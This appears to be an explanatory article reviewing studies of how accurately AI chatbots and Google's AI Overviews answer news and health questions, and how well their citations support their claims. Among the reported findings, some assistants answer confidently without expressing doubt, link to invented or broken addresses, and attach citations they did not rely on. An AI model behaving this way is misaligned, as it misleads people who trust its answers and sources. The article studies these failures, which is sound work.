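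All three models agreed on the cause of only 54.5% of the errors, so the figures for the smaller categories are rough. The researchers also warn that search and reasoning can't be cleanly separated, because the language model writes the search queries and chooses which pages to trust. Still, with search switched off, the chatbots' accuracy on the US and Canada questions fell by 31 to 46 percentage points. Grok 4's errors rose from 0.8 to 12.2 a day, out of 25 questions.

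The same failure can happen with a conventional search engine, because the right article may be missing from the first page and a similar one may be near the top. But the user sees the headline, date and outlet before taking a figure from an article, and has nine other results to compare.

### Questions with a mistake in them

People often misremember a name or mix up two events. To imitate this, the researchers altered one detail in questions drawn from US and Canadian news and gave 100 of the altered questions to each of four chatbots. One question asked who made up the group of six survivors of an avalanche near Lake Tahoe. The BBC had described the nine people who died, and one of the options repeated that description word for word. Another option was "insufficient information to answer".

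| Chatbot | Answered correctly | Noticed the false detail |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 19% | 36% |

On unaltered questions about the same news, these four scored between 88% and 96%. Random guessing among six options would score about 17%, so GPT-5 did hardly better than chance. It accepted the false detail 64% of the time.

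Grok 4 often reached the right answer without mentioning the mistake in the question, apparently because its search found the correct facts anyway. Claude usually spotted the mistake but then often chose a wrong option. Claude's behaviour may be more useful to readers, because a warning that the question looks wrong gives them a reason to check, unlike a confident answer built on the mistake.

These scores come from questions designed to mislead, asked only in English over four days. The researchers present them as a test of the systems' limits, not as an estimate of everyday performance. Because each chatbot now has a successor, the exact scores matter less than how far accuracy fell on these questions. A chatbot that scores above 90% on well-formed questions may do much worse when someone asks about a half-remembered headline.

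### Whole answers, marked by journalists

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC instead had people mark complete answers. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. The questions came from audience searches, such as "Why did Justin Trudeau resign?" Journalists marked 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them.

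Journalists rated each answer on accuracy, sourcing, separation of opinion from fact, added editorial comment, and context. For each criterion they could choose "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know". A significant accuracy issue was one that could materially mislead the reader. The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers, and at least one issue of any size in 81%. Significant issues were most common in sourcing, at 31% of answers, followed by accuracy at 20% and context at 14%.

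Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, compared with 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity. Almost all of that gap came from sourcing. Each assistant had significant accuracy issues in 18% to 22% of its answers, so the overall figure of 45% is not a factual error rate.

Many of the errors were out-of-date facts. When broadcasters asked in late May 2025 who the Pope was, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis at least once, although he had died in April. Copilot gave the date of his death in the same answer. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

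The 20% rate of serious inaccuracy in the EBU study is hard to compare with the 5% to 10% error rates of the best chatbots in the BBC news quiz, because an answer of several paragraphs has more chances to go wrong. If each statement had a 98% chance of being right, independently of the others, an answer with ten statements would contain at least one error about 18% of the time (1 − 0.98^10). The assistants in the EBU study were also older, and were the free versions.

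Broadcasters that normally block AI crawlers lifted the block for the test, which helped the assistants. However, the prompts asked each assistant to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible, which added an instruction it could fail to follow. The markers also worked for organisations that compete with assistants for an audience and want regulators to act. Blind marking kept them from favouring one assistant over another, but they could still have been strict with all four.

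### Have newer models done better?

When researchers have run the same test twice, accuracy has usually improved. In Oumi's tests, it rose from 85% to 91% in four months. In the BBC's results, the share of answers with significant issues of any kind fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% by mid-2025, and the share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%. The BBC's first round used paid versions of three of the four assistants and the second used only free ones, so the comparison may understate the improvement.

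The EBU does not seem to have repeated the international study. In July 2026 it was still citing the 2025 figures in its campaign for rules on AI and news, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Other groups have tested later models with narrower questions. Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). Forum AI's higher figure, a 90% failure rate, also counts bias and poor choice of sources.

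NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false stories, regularly tests whether chatbots repeat claims it has debunked. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that they did so 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. Over that year, the chatbots gained web search and their refusal rate fell from 31% to zero. If all the remaining replies corrected the false claim, the share of correct replies also rose, from 51% to 65%. Which increase matters more depends on whether a refusal would have sent the person to a better source.

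NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 chatbots, including ChatGPT-5.2, repeated false claims a little over 28% of the time in January 2026. Six months later Lin and Blachez (2026), also at NewsGuard, tested 11 tools on ten false claims favourable to China. The tools repeated them 24% of the time in English and 33% in Mandarin. Lin and Blachez attribute the difference to the far greater amount of state-sponsored material on Mandarin websites. Like the Hindi results, this suggests that accuracy in a language depends heavily on what a search in that language turns up. Ten claims is a small sample, though, and NewsGuard picks claims that are already spreading.

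### The missing comparison

To decide whether to use an assistant in place of a ranked engine, a person would need to know, besides these error rates, how often people reach the right answer from a list of links, for the same questions and with the effort they would normally make. An overview that is right 91% of the time would be a clear improvement if people using ordinary results got 80% of SimpleQA right before giving up, but a step back if they got 97%. Oumi did not test how people do with ordinary results. Suzgun and colleagues wanted a group of human readers for their news questions, but could not organise one fast enough to keep up with each day's stories.

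Individual errors suggest that reading the linked pages would correct some of the overview's answers but not others. One SimpleQA question asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma joined the Classical Music Hall of Fame. The overview said there was no record of his induction, but it linked to the organisation's website, which lists him. Someone who opened the page would probably have found his name. Asked when Bob Marley's home became a museum, the overview said 1987, but the museum opened in May 1986. It cited a Facebook page without the date, a travel blog that was vague about it, and a Wikipedia article that gave both years. Reading those three pages would not have settled the date, though the ordinary search results might have led to a better page.

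Search results sometimes show that the summary above them is wrong. In late 2025 Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. The answer in the overview was that there were no credible reports of his death. Directly below it was a *Daily Mail* headline about the mystery surrounding his death. A standalone assistant making the same mistake would have had no list of results underneath to reveal it.

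In a test from August 2026, NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions based on false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran to four search engines as well as six chatbots. One question, described in Abu-Fadel's *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (2026), asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the chatbots mostly pushed back and passed on falsehoods uncritically less often than the search engines. The AI summaries above search results did less well than the chatbots, but still pushed back most of the time.

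That is a much better result for chatbots than the false-premise scores in the Stanford audit. The models were newer, but the questions were also different. Journalists and fact-checkers write about prominent propaganda, so a search can find the correction, but there is no published correction of a detail that a researcher has just invented.

NPR compared what the systems displayed. A page of links can include a propaganda site and three reports that contradict it, and what the reader believes depends on which ones they open.

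## Whether the cited pages support the answers

Opening a linked page helps a reader only if the page contains what the answer attributes to it. Accuracy scores miss this, because a marker with an answer key never has to follow a link. Researchers who do follow the links mostly build on two measures that Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined:

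citation recall = statements that their citations fully support ÷ statements that need a source

citation precision = citations that support their statement ÷ all citations

If an answer makes ten statements and has only one citation, which supports the statement it is attached to, its citation precision is 100% and its recall is 10%. Citing every page on the web for every sentence would give high recall but very low precision.

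Suppose a household with two cars asks an assistant which costs less to run, and the reply makes ten statements that need a source. Two of them, on servicing and resale value, have no link. The other eight have ten links between them. Six of these statements, with seven of the links, are fully supported by the linked pages. Of the other two, the petrol price links to a page with last year's price, and the hybrid's insurance cost links to two pages about a different model.

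| Measure | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Citation recall | 6 ÷ 10 | 60% |
| Citation precision | 7 ÷ 10 | 70% |
| Support among statements with a link | 6 ÷ 8 | 75% |
| Answers with every statement supported | 0 ÷ 1 | 0% |

All four figures describe the same answer fairly. The company that makes the assistant could advertise the 75% while a critic quoted the zero.

### The 2023 baseline

Liu and colleagues set rules for doubtful cases. They counted almost every sentence about the outside world as needing a source, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another. They treated a page as supporting a sentence if an ordinary listener would agree that the sentence holds "according to this page". If a sentence says cycling improves heart health and lowers cholesterol, and links to one page on each, neither page supports the whole sentence but the two together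 do, so both links count as precise.

"Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines" tested Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat on 1,450 queries in February and March 2023. The queries ranged from past Google searches to essay questions from the entrance exam of All Souls College, Oxford. Thirty-four paid raters read the answers and the linked pages, spending about four minutes on each answer. On average, the citations fully supported 51.5% of the statements, and 74.5% of the citations supported the statement they were attached to.

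YouChat rarely cited anything, and its recall of 11.1% lowers the first average. The other three systems had recalls between 58.7% and 68.7%. Recall was also higher when the web contained a ready answer. It was 63.4% for questions with a short answer on Wikipedia and 44.3% for the All Souls essays, where the systems had to compose more of the text themselves. These products have since changed too much for the figures to describe any current assistant, but later researchers still use the definitions.

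### Tracing a quotation to its article

Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports a test that the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University ran in February 2025. The researchers copied passages from 200 articles, ten from each of 20 news publishers, and asked eight AI search tools for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3.

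The tools seldom expressed doubt or declined to answer. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 passages, expressed doubt 15 times and never declined to answer. Only Copilot declined more questions than it answered. Grok 3 also linked to error pages in 154 of its 200 citations, and over half of Gemini's responses cited broken or invented URLs. Some tools identified the right article but linked to a copy on Yahoo News or AOL.

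The 60% error rate comes from a test of whether chatbots could identify the publisher of a pasted passage, though people sometimes quote it as the error rate of AI search. Few people use chatbots for this task, and the test did not examine whether a linked page supports a statement. The researchers also chose only passages for which an ordinary Google search returned the original among its first three results, so ranked search was certain to succeed on all of them. This choice does show that the articles were easy to find, which makes errors by tools that were allowed to read them hard to excuse. Some publishers had blocked the tools' crawlers, though, and for those articles the right response was to say that the source could not be identified.

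All eight tools have since received newer models. Invented addresses were also the easiest failure for a reader to notice. A working link to a page that doesn't contain the claim takes longer to catch, because the reader has to search the whole page to find that out.

### Long research reports

Several assistants now offer a "deep research" mode, which searches repeatedly and writes a long report with many citations. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared such modes with ordinary AI search in August 2025, using 303 questions and nine systems. The questions included 168 debate questions, such as why alternative energy cannot effectively replace fossil fuels, and 135 from experts in fields such as meteorology and medicine.

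A judge model compared the statements in each answer with every source the system listed, making about 80,000 comparisons. This let the team distinguish statements that no listed source supported from those that had a supporting source but were linked to a different one. In the ordinary modes of You.com, Perplexity and Bing's chatbot, between 40% and 68% of citations supported the statements they were attached to. The next table covers the deep research modes and GPT-5's ordinary web search.

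| System | Relevant statements that no listed source supports | Citations that support their statement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| Gemini deep research | 53.6% | 50.3% or 40.3% (the paper gives both) |
| GPT-5 web search | 58.9% | 31.4% |
| You.com deep research | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 90.2% | 62.1% |
| Perplexity deep research | 97.5% | 58.0% |

Perplexity's row looks contradictory because most of its citations were accurate, yet almost nothing it said had support. On average, its reports had about 30 statements and only about six citations, and the judge considered fewer than a quarter of the statements relevant to the question. Perplexity may have cited its background remarks properly and left the statements that answered the question without citations.

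GPT-5's deep research mode did far better than its ordinary search, which suggests that a system given more time can support what it writes. I would not lean on the exact figures, however: 

the paper gives 87.5% for three different measures (relevant statements, necessary sources and the share of possible correct citations that the answer made), and 12.5% is exactly the remainder. Measures that count such different things would rarely agree to the decimal, so the row may contain a copying error. At Perplexity and You.com, deep research made support worse. Their ordinary modes left between 23% and 47% of statements without support.

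The judge model is another weak point. Its verdicts on 100 comparisons correlated at 0.62 with human verdicts, which the researchers call moderate agreement.

### Two audits of AI Overviews

Xu and colleagues used a more lenient test in their audit of trending queries, which found that cited pages failed to support 11.0% of the claims in AI Overviews. They broke each overview into single claims, about 13 on average, and had a judge model compare each claim with the full text of every page the overview cited. A claim passed if any of those pages contained it, even if the link beside it led to a different page.

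The pages clearly supported 84.6% of the claims and loosely supported another 4.4%. They contradicted 2.7%. For example, one overview described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon, while its sources described a flight that loops around the Moon without entering orbit. For 1.4% of the claims, the cited pages disagreed with each other. For the remaining 7.0%, no page the researchers could read mentioned the claim. One overview, for instance, named AXS as a seller of Coachella tickets, but its sources listed only other sellers.

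Every claim had support in 41.9% of overviews. If unsupported claims were scattered at random, about 22% of overviews with 13 claims would be fully supported (0.89^12.9). Unsupported claims therefore seem to cluster in some overviews, although variation in length also explains part of the gap. In 205 overviews (2.7%), fewer than half the claims had support.

The method accounts for some of the 11.0% of claims that failed the check. Weather pages had changed by the time the researchers fetched them, so a correct temperature could fail, and only 48% of claims in the climate category were supported. The researchers also did not read pages on Facebook, YouTube, Reddit and similar sites. If those pages supported every failed claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. The true rate could also be higher than 11.0%, because the program that split the overviews into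 claims missed about one fact in six.

Oumi, the start-up that tested AI Overviews on SimpleQA for the *New York Times*, found a much higher rate of unsupported claims in the same product a few weeks earlier. Its February 2026 round found support for only 67% of claims, and only 39% of the overviews were both correct and fully supported. Oumi checked the claims only against the extracts that Google's links highlight, not the full pages.

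### More often right, less often supported

While accuracy rose from 85% to 91% between Oumi's two rounds, the share of correct answers whose links did not fully support them also rose, from 37% under Gemini 2 to 56% under Gemini 3, as the *New York Times* article reported. Multiplying the percentages gives the make-up of 100 overviews in each round:

| | Gemini 2, October 2025 | Gemini 3, February 2026 |
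|---|---|---|
| Correct and fully supported | 54 | 40 |
| Correct but not fully supported | 31 | 51 |
| Wrong | 15 | 9 |

(Oumi's direct count for the second round is 39 correct and fully supported, so rounding accounts for a small difference.)

Accuracy here depends only on whether the overview answers the question correctly, whereas full support depends on every claim in it. If a newer model adds three true details from memory, its accuracy stays the same but its support falls. Length alone can also lower the share of overviews that are fully supported. If each claim had a 90% chance of support, independently of the others, 59% of five-claim overviews would be fully supported, but only 35% of ten-claim ones. Oumi does not report whether the overviews grew longer.

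The model may also use pages that it never cites. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. The records included the search results each assistant received, so the researchers could compare its answers with pages it had found but not cited. A notable share of claims matched those uncited pages. Other claims matched nothing the search had returned and probably came from the model's training. These were often inaccurate, so a claim that the cited pages don't support may be false, rather than true but missing a citation.

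A model can also add links to sentences it would have written anyway. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model had relied on the documents it cited, and found that in up to 57% of citations it had not. The document may still contain the fact, in which case the reader can check it. But a model that writes first and looks for a link afterwards will sometimes pick a page that covers the topic and lacks the detail.

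Oumi's data cannot distinguish between these explanations. Whichever applies, a person who gets a correct but unsupported answer cannot easily tell that it is correct. "Even when the answer is true, how can you know it is true?" asked Manos Koukoumidis, Oumi's chief executive. A careful reader could open the link, fail to find the claim and reject a correct answer.

### Why the figures range so widely

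The share of unsupported statements in these studies ranges from 11% to 97.5%, partly because the products differ and partly because the studies measured different things.

| Study | What it counted | What had to contain the claim | Who marked it | Share without full support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Sentences | The pages linked in that sentence | People | 48.5% |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | Relevant statements | Any source the system listed | Judge model | 12.5% to 97.5% |
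| Xu and colleagues | Single facts | Any page the overview cited, in full | Judge model | 11.0% |
| Oumi | Claims | The extracts Google highlighted | Judge model | 33% |

The two audits of AI Overviews are the most useful pair to compare because they tested nearly the same product. Suppose an overview gives the hybrid's fuel economy and boot space, and links to a highlighted sentence about fuel in a magazine review. If the boot space appears further down the review, Xu and colleagues, who check the whole page, would pass both claims. Oumi, which checks only the highlighted extract, would fail the boot space claim, though it acknowledges that Google's model may have used text outside the extracts. Oumi's test suits readers who look only at the highlighted sentence, and the whole-page test suits those willing to read everything.

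*The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of Reddit's AI search feature, Reddit Answers, avoids choosing between such tests by separating the comments that an answer quotes, those it lists without quoting and those the system retrieved but never showed. A claim supported only by the unshown comments has a basis that the user cannot see.

Counting answers instead of statements changes the result even more, since 89.0% of claims but only 41.9% of overviews had full support. The two units seem to have been confused in later accounts of SourceCheckup, an evaluation of medical answers published in *Nature Communications* in 2025. Suzgun and colleagues report that 30–50% of individual medical statements may lack adequate support. Xu and colleagues report that 50–90% of statements lacked full support in a 2025 evaluation, apparently the same one. The share without full support would normally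 be higher for whole answers than for statements, so one of these ranges may describe answers, and neither is a safe summary of the study.

Statements without links cause a similar problem. The two in the household's answer lower recall but don't affect precision. An assistant that never searches has no citations, so its recall is zero however accurate it is. Amani and colleagues gave several models the same 1,000 prompts. GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. GPT-5.3-chat's answers scored higher for factuality without a search (3.97 out of 5) than with one (3.50), probably because it searched when the question was hard.

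Researchers also have to decide how to treat pages they cannot open. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues could not read about 15% of the addresses and excluded them. In *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption*, Zhang, He and Yao (2026) fetched only 76.4% of the pages in a set of citations from ChatGPT, Google and Perplexity. If one of the household's three bad links had led to a paywall, excluding it would raise precision from 70% to 78% (7 ÷ 9). That figure would be too high if the page did not contain the fact, which nobody could check. Oumi avoided this problem by keeping only overviews whose highlighted passages it could find, though those may differ from the rest.

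How well the cited pages support an answer also depends on the question. SimpleQA questions are about obscure details, on which a cited page may be vague, while trending queries concern events that many news sites have just covered. Debate questions prompt opinions and generalisations that no single page states in the same form.

Finally, the judges vary in quality. Xu and colleagues' judge matched people on 98 of 100 sampled verdicts and was too generous on the other two. Oumi reports error rates of 0% and about 3% for its own judge, based on a hand check of 25 accurate overviews, which is too few to estimate such low rates reliably. Oumi also sells tools for building such judges, so it had a commercial reason to publicise a problem its tools detect.

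### Google's defence

Google published the blog post *AI Overviews* in May 2024, after its search summaries gave a run of embarrassing answers, including advice to use glue to make cheese stick to pizza. The post said overviews generally don't "hallucinate" as other language-model products might, because Google built them to show only information backed by top web results. It attributed most errors to the system misreading a query or a page, or finding little good information. Google repeated the argument in its March 2025 guide to AI Overviews and AI Mode.

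Cited pages supported 89% of the claims in the larger audit, which fits the modest version of this claim reasonably well. The stronger version, that overviews show only supported information, is wrong, because about one claim in 20 remains unsupported even after the most generous correction. Google's blog post also attributed most errors to misreading, but claims that no cited page mentioned were about 2.6 times as common as claims that a page contradicted. Part of that gap could come from pages that Google's system read and did not cite. None of these audits ran AI Overviews and chatbots through the same test.

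An overview can also score well for citation support and still be wrong, because the page it cites is false. When people asked Google how many rocks they should eat, the overview linked to a satirical article that a geology software company had republished. Thomas Germain, a BBC podcast host, later showed how easily someone can exploit this. He published a post ranking himself first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs, based on a championship he had made up. A day later, Google's answer put him first and cited the invented win.

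### What a ranked list does instead

A ranked engine largely avoids the problem, because it copies the extract under each link from the linked page, or at least from the version Google last crawled. Copied words can still mislead. For example, a reviewer might write that the maker claims 60 miles per gallon for the hybrid but that the car managed 49 on the road. An extract that ends before the second figure gives the household the wrong mileage. Extracts can also be out of date because pages change, which is also why the audit could not check weather pages.

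The risk is greater when Google shows one extract in a box at the top of the results page, called a featured snippet, because the reader sees it as the answer. In its 2024 post, Google reported, as praise for AI Overviews, that they were about as accurate as featured snippets. This implies that the snippets were wrong about as often, even though they quoted real pages. Google published no accuracy figures for either.

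Assistants can gain some of the ranked list's reliability by copying more from the pages they cite, but their answers then tend to be less useful. In the 2023 test, systems whose sentences stayed closest to the cited text had higher citation precision. Bing Chat copied most and had the best precision, 89.5%, but markers rated its answers the least useful. For example, when asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied accurate sentences about biological evolution instead. Across the four systems, usefulness and precision had a correlation of −0.96, though four systems are too few to establish a general rule.

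## Health questions, from the sources to the person's decision

Health is the field where researchers have measured every step of a search, from the pages a system reads to what a person decides to do next. People also commonly ask assistants about health. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of the advice that language models give patients, cites a study of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, nearly one in five of which concerned personal symptoms or conditions. A parent whose child has bumped their head wants to know whether to call a doctor, and an answer is useful only if it helps them decide correctly.

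### Where health overviews get their information

For *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) entered 3,611 health questions into Google between 16 and 18 September 2026. The questions came from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of realistic health conversations, for which physicians wrote a marking scheme for each question. The team saved each AI Overview, the pages it cited and the first five ordinary results, excluding videos.

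Google showed an overview for 96.4% of the HealthBench questions, compared with 13.7% of the trending queries in Xu and colleagues' audit. The share for ordinary health searches may be lower than 96.4%, because half of these questions are longer than 30 words and Google shows overviews more often for full questions.

The overviews cited 44.4% of the pages in the top five, although those that cited anything cited 8.5 pages on average, enough to include all five. When the pages for all the questions are pooled, 6,412 of the 31,688 distinct pages are shared, a Jaccard similarity of 0.20. Grossman and colleagues found 0.18 for a general mix of queries, so health does not seem to be a special case.

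| Site | Share of overview citations | Share of top-five results |
|---|---|---|
| US National Institutes of Health | 12.5% | 12.1% |
| Cleveland Clinic | 4.7% | 8.0% |
| Mayo Clinic | 3.9% | 5.8% |
| NHS (UK) | 1.5% | 3.1% |
| WebMD | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Healthline | 1.8% | 1.3% |

Agnoli and colleagues describe this as a shift from academic and government sites towards commercial publishers. They are right about the direction, but the shift is modest. WebMD and Healthline together supplied 3.8% of the overviews' citations, compared with 2.7% of the ordinary results, and the largest source was the same in both.

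The team also scored every readable page on six criteria from two established checklists for health websites, such as whether it names a qualified author, discloses funding or shows a date. Ordinary results did better on four criteria and no worse on the other two. The widest gap was in credentials, where 64% of ordinary results had a credentialed author or reviewer or came from a recognised institution, compared with 59% of the overviews' pages.

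Agnoli and colleagues present this as a contrast with Xu and colleagues' audit, but in that audit, too, the first five ordinary results did slightly better than the overviews' sources.

### Links that don't carry the advice

The overviews had no sources for 9.4% of the questions, and for 17.6% of the high-risk ones, which include possible emergencies. Long questions explain part of this. For single questions of 44 words or fewer, the figures were 5.8% overall and 7.5% for high-risk questions.

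The team checked the remaining links with HallOumi, the classifier Oumi had used on AI Overviews for the *New York Times*. Each paragraph or bullet point counted as one statement, and a statement passed if a page linked at that point supported at least half of its factual sentences. Pages linked elsewhere in the overview did not count, which makes this a harder test than Xu and colleagues' audit, where support from any cited page counted.

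Only about half of the 24,060 statements could go through the check. Another 20.8% were factual statements with no link, and the rest were headings, conversational lines or statements whose pages the team could not fully read. HallOumi passed 47.1% of the statements it checked, but it was too strict. Two people judged 100 statements by hand and found 67 supported, of which the classifier had passed 51 (76.1%). It had correctly failed 30 of the other 33 (90.9%). The standard correction uses both rates:

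true share = (0.471 + 0.909 − 1) ÷ (0.761 + 0.909 − 1) = 0.567

An estimated 56.7% of the cited statements had a supporting link. The margin of error is wide (45.3% to 68.6%), mostly because only 100 statements were checked by hand. When factual statements with no link are also counted, the share with a supporting link falls to about 40%, which is roughly the citation recall. It matters which of these numbers a person quotes, as it does with SourceCheckup, a medical evaluation that later papers report in conflicting ways.

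In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview advised keeping the child awake, but none of the pages it cited for that advice mentioned it.

### Physicians' marking schemes

HealthBench's marking schemes award points for content an answer should include and deduct points for content it should avoid. An answer might gain seven points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and lose eight for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. GPT-4.1 marked the overviews against 41,180 such criteria, typically 12 per question. On a sample that physicians had also marked, it agreed with them slightly more than they agreed with each other.

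The overviews earned 38.2% of the available points, but they lost many of the rest for leaving things out, not for being wrong. They earned 54.2% on accuracy criteria, where 89% of the lost points were for omissions, and 21.6% on completeness. The overviews averaged 283 words, while the physicians wrote their scoring schemes with longer chatbot replies in mind, and longer overviews tended to score higher. A short summary that covers four of the twelve points a doctor would make may still be reasonable at the top of a results page, depending on which four points it includes.

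The errors they did make are more worrying. The physicians had named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid for 2,065 questions, and 22.2% of the overviews made at least one such claim. One example is advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. On HealthBench's general check for factual errors, 93.4% of overviews passed, but 28% of those still made a claim the physicians had warned against. A general check can easily miss an error that a specialist would expect.

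The overviews did better on emergencies. For 413 questions where the right answer was to seek care, 94.9% of the overviews gave that advice with suitable urgency, and about 21 did not.

### Why support and accuracy came apart

Agnoli and colleagues found no relation between the share of an overview's statements that its links supported and the overview's clinical score, which combines accuracy and completeness. The correlation was 0.01, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Overviews without citations scored 40.4%, and those with citations scored 39.2%.

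The researchers suggest that the pages may be out of date or differ from medical consensus, or that the model may have made little use of the pages it cites. They cannot tell from their data which of these explanations are correct.

Another, more ordinary explanation probably accounts for some of the result. Citation support concerns the sentences in an answer, while most of the lost marks were for missing sentences. If the overview for the child's head injury leaves out repeated vomiting as a warning sign, it loses marks however well its links support the rest. The classifier's mistakes would also make any real relation harder to detect. The finding is still a useful warning to readers that they can't tell from the number or quality of the links whether an answer has left out something important.

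Agnoli and colleagues recommend that Google turn off overviews for complex or risky health questions. That would help if people did better with the ordinary results, but the team assessed those results only for source quality, not accuracy. A page from a reputable clinic can fail to answer the question, and it might have scored just as badly under the physicians' marking schemes.

### Marking the search results too

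Fernández-Pichel, Pichel and Losada (2024), in *Evaluating Search Engines and Large Language Models for Answering Health Questions*, scored four search engines and seven language models on 150 yes-or-no questions with answers based on medical consensus, such as whether dexamethasone is a good treatment for croup. The search engines were Google, Bing, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo, and the language models answered without searching. For the search engines, a program picked the most relevant passages from each of the top 20 pages, and GPT-3 read them and recorded "yes", "no" or no answer.

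Between 50% and 70% of the search results gave the right answer, compared with about 80% of the models' replies. Much of the gap came from pages that didn't answer the question. Among the pages that did, 80% to 90% were right, about the same as the models' replies.

The researchers also simulated two kinds of searcher. The "lazy" one accepted the first clear answer and needed about two results to find it. The "diligent" one collected three answers, went with the majority, and needed about five results. The lazy searcher did as well as the diligent one or better. The researchers concluded that both did worse than the models overall, even though they skipped unhelpful pages.

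The simulation favours search in that the program reads each page without tiring or misunderstanding it, but it leaves out a person's ability to notice that a page is selling the remedy it recommends. The models' scores depended heavily on how the question was worded. Telling a model to answer as an expert generally worked best, but few patients would think to do that. Even with that wording, GPT-4 scored only 68% on one of the three sets of 50 questions. All these models are now several generations old.

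Search engines also did badly on the few questions that every model got wrong. In the COVID-19 set, 53% of the top ten results were correct on average, but only 6% were correct for these questions. Switching from one tool to the other would seldom have helped the person asking them.

The team then gave five of the models passages from Google's top results. The weakest model gained most, rising from 36% to over 70% accuracy on one set of questions, though most of the changes were too small to be statistically reliable on 50 questions. On COVID-19, four of the five models got worse. The models hardly ever failed when given three correct passages, but their accuracy fell sharply when all three were wrong. The passages clearly affected the models' answers, so the lack of any such effect in the Google audit may mean that Google's overviews rely more on what the model learned in training.

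### When a person has to use the answer

None of these tests included a patient. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran a randomised study with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, from a common cold to a bleed on the brain, and agreed on the right course of action for each. Four other doctors listed the conditions a sensible person should consider.

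Each participant read up to two scenarios as if they were at home with the symptoms. They then chose one of five actions, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions that led them to that choice. Three groups had to consult an assistant, either OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the web. The fourth group could use whatever they normally would, and most of them used a search engine or went straight to a trusted site, usually the NHS's.

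When the researchers gave the models the full scenario and the same two questions, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average. People using the same models did so in under 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using the models. If a third of the assistants' users got it right, about 47% of the control group did.

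Transcripts of the conversations let the team see where the knowledge went missing.

| How often a relevant condition came up | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers alone, with the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned at some point in the conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Named in the person's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

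The drop from the top row to the middle one comes largely from what people typed. The researchers read 30 conversations, and in 16 of them the opening message gave only part of the relevant information. In seven of those, the person added more later, sometimes because the model asked. Others asked narrow questions, such as whether the symptoms could be stress, and got an answer about stress, whereas a doctor would have asked for the rest of the relevant information.

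The models also made mistakes of their own. Two people sent very similar descriptions of a bleed on the brain. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The success rate then fell by about half between the conversations and people's final answers. The assistants suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34.0% of them were relevant. Of the conditions in people's final answers, 38.7% were relevant, so people were hardly better than chance at picking out the good suggestions. Command R+'s web search did not noticeably help its users.

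The 94.9% figure probably overstates the models' performance. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, with no penalty for wrong ones. People listed 1.33 conditions on average, and a model asked to name every relevant condition is likely to list more, which would explain some of the gap.

The comparison is fairer for the choice of action, where everyone had to pick one of five options. The models alone were right 56.3% of the time. People were right 43.0% of the time across all four groups, with no significant difference between those who had an assistant and those who didn't. All four groups tended to underestimate how serious the problem was. Bean and colleagues state their conclusion more strongly on their university's website, writing that people are "better off using online searches or their own judgment". That holds for identifying the condition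 but not for deciding where to go, which matters more to the patient.

The participants weren't ill and were working from written scenarios. Someone with a real headache knows details that a written scenario leaves out, and has more reason to keep asking questions. The conversations also took place between August and October 2024, with models that their makers have since replaced.

### Finding the right service

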